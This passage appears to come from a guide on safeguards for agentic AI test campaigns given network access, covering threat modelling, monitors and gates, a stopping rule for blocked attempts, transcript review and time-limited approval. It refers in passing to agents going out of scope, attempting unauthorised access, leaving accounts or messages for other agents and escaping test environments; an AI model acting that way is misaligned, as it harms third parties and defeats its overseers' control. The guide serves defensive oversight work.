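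If none of these applies, the tester moves on to the evidence, starting with threat modelling. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* uses this term for working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also recommends short-lived credentials that the tester can revoke. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes voluntary guidance led by two US federal security agencies, CISA and the NSA, as the US government's most detailed on securing sandboxes during AI tests.

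Before connecting, the tester should have:

- a written estimate that labels each input as measured, borrowed or assumed, and shows the result with a heavy tail;
- trials of the monitor, filter and connection check, in the numbers calculated above, using the same models as the campaign;
- a pass on each separate limit, including those for injury, exposed data, deception and unauthorised access;
- a small batch of offline runs whose transcripts somebody has read;
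- approval from a person who doesn't need the results and has the power to refuse.

The campaign should start with a few runs at a time. It stops immediately if an agent reaches a third party outside the agreed scope, if the monitor or gate fails, or if an agent finds accounts or messages left by another agent. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that the evidence behind good practice for multi-agent systems is still developing, so a tester shouldn't assume that runs will stay separate.

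The campaign also needs a stopping rule for blocked attempts, because they show whether the estimate was right. If 8.2% of runs go out of scope, the first 30 should include two or three such runs. There is only about a 3% chance of six or more, so the tester should stop at the sixth and find out why, even if the gate blocked every attempt. This requires someone to read the transcripts. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators follow an agent's work, find what needs closer attention and check their interpretation against the transcript.

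The estimate no longer holds if the tester changes the model, even to a new version from the same developer, because attack rates in AISI's simulations differed widely between versions. It also no longer holds if the tester changes the prompt or monitor, adds tools or lengthens the run, or if news emerges that agents have escaped from a similar environment. The tester can't reuse the old figure for the share of attacks stopped either, given AISI's findings on monitoring.

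The approval should also have an expiry date, perhaps three months away, after which the connection closes unless somebody renews the decision.
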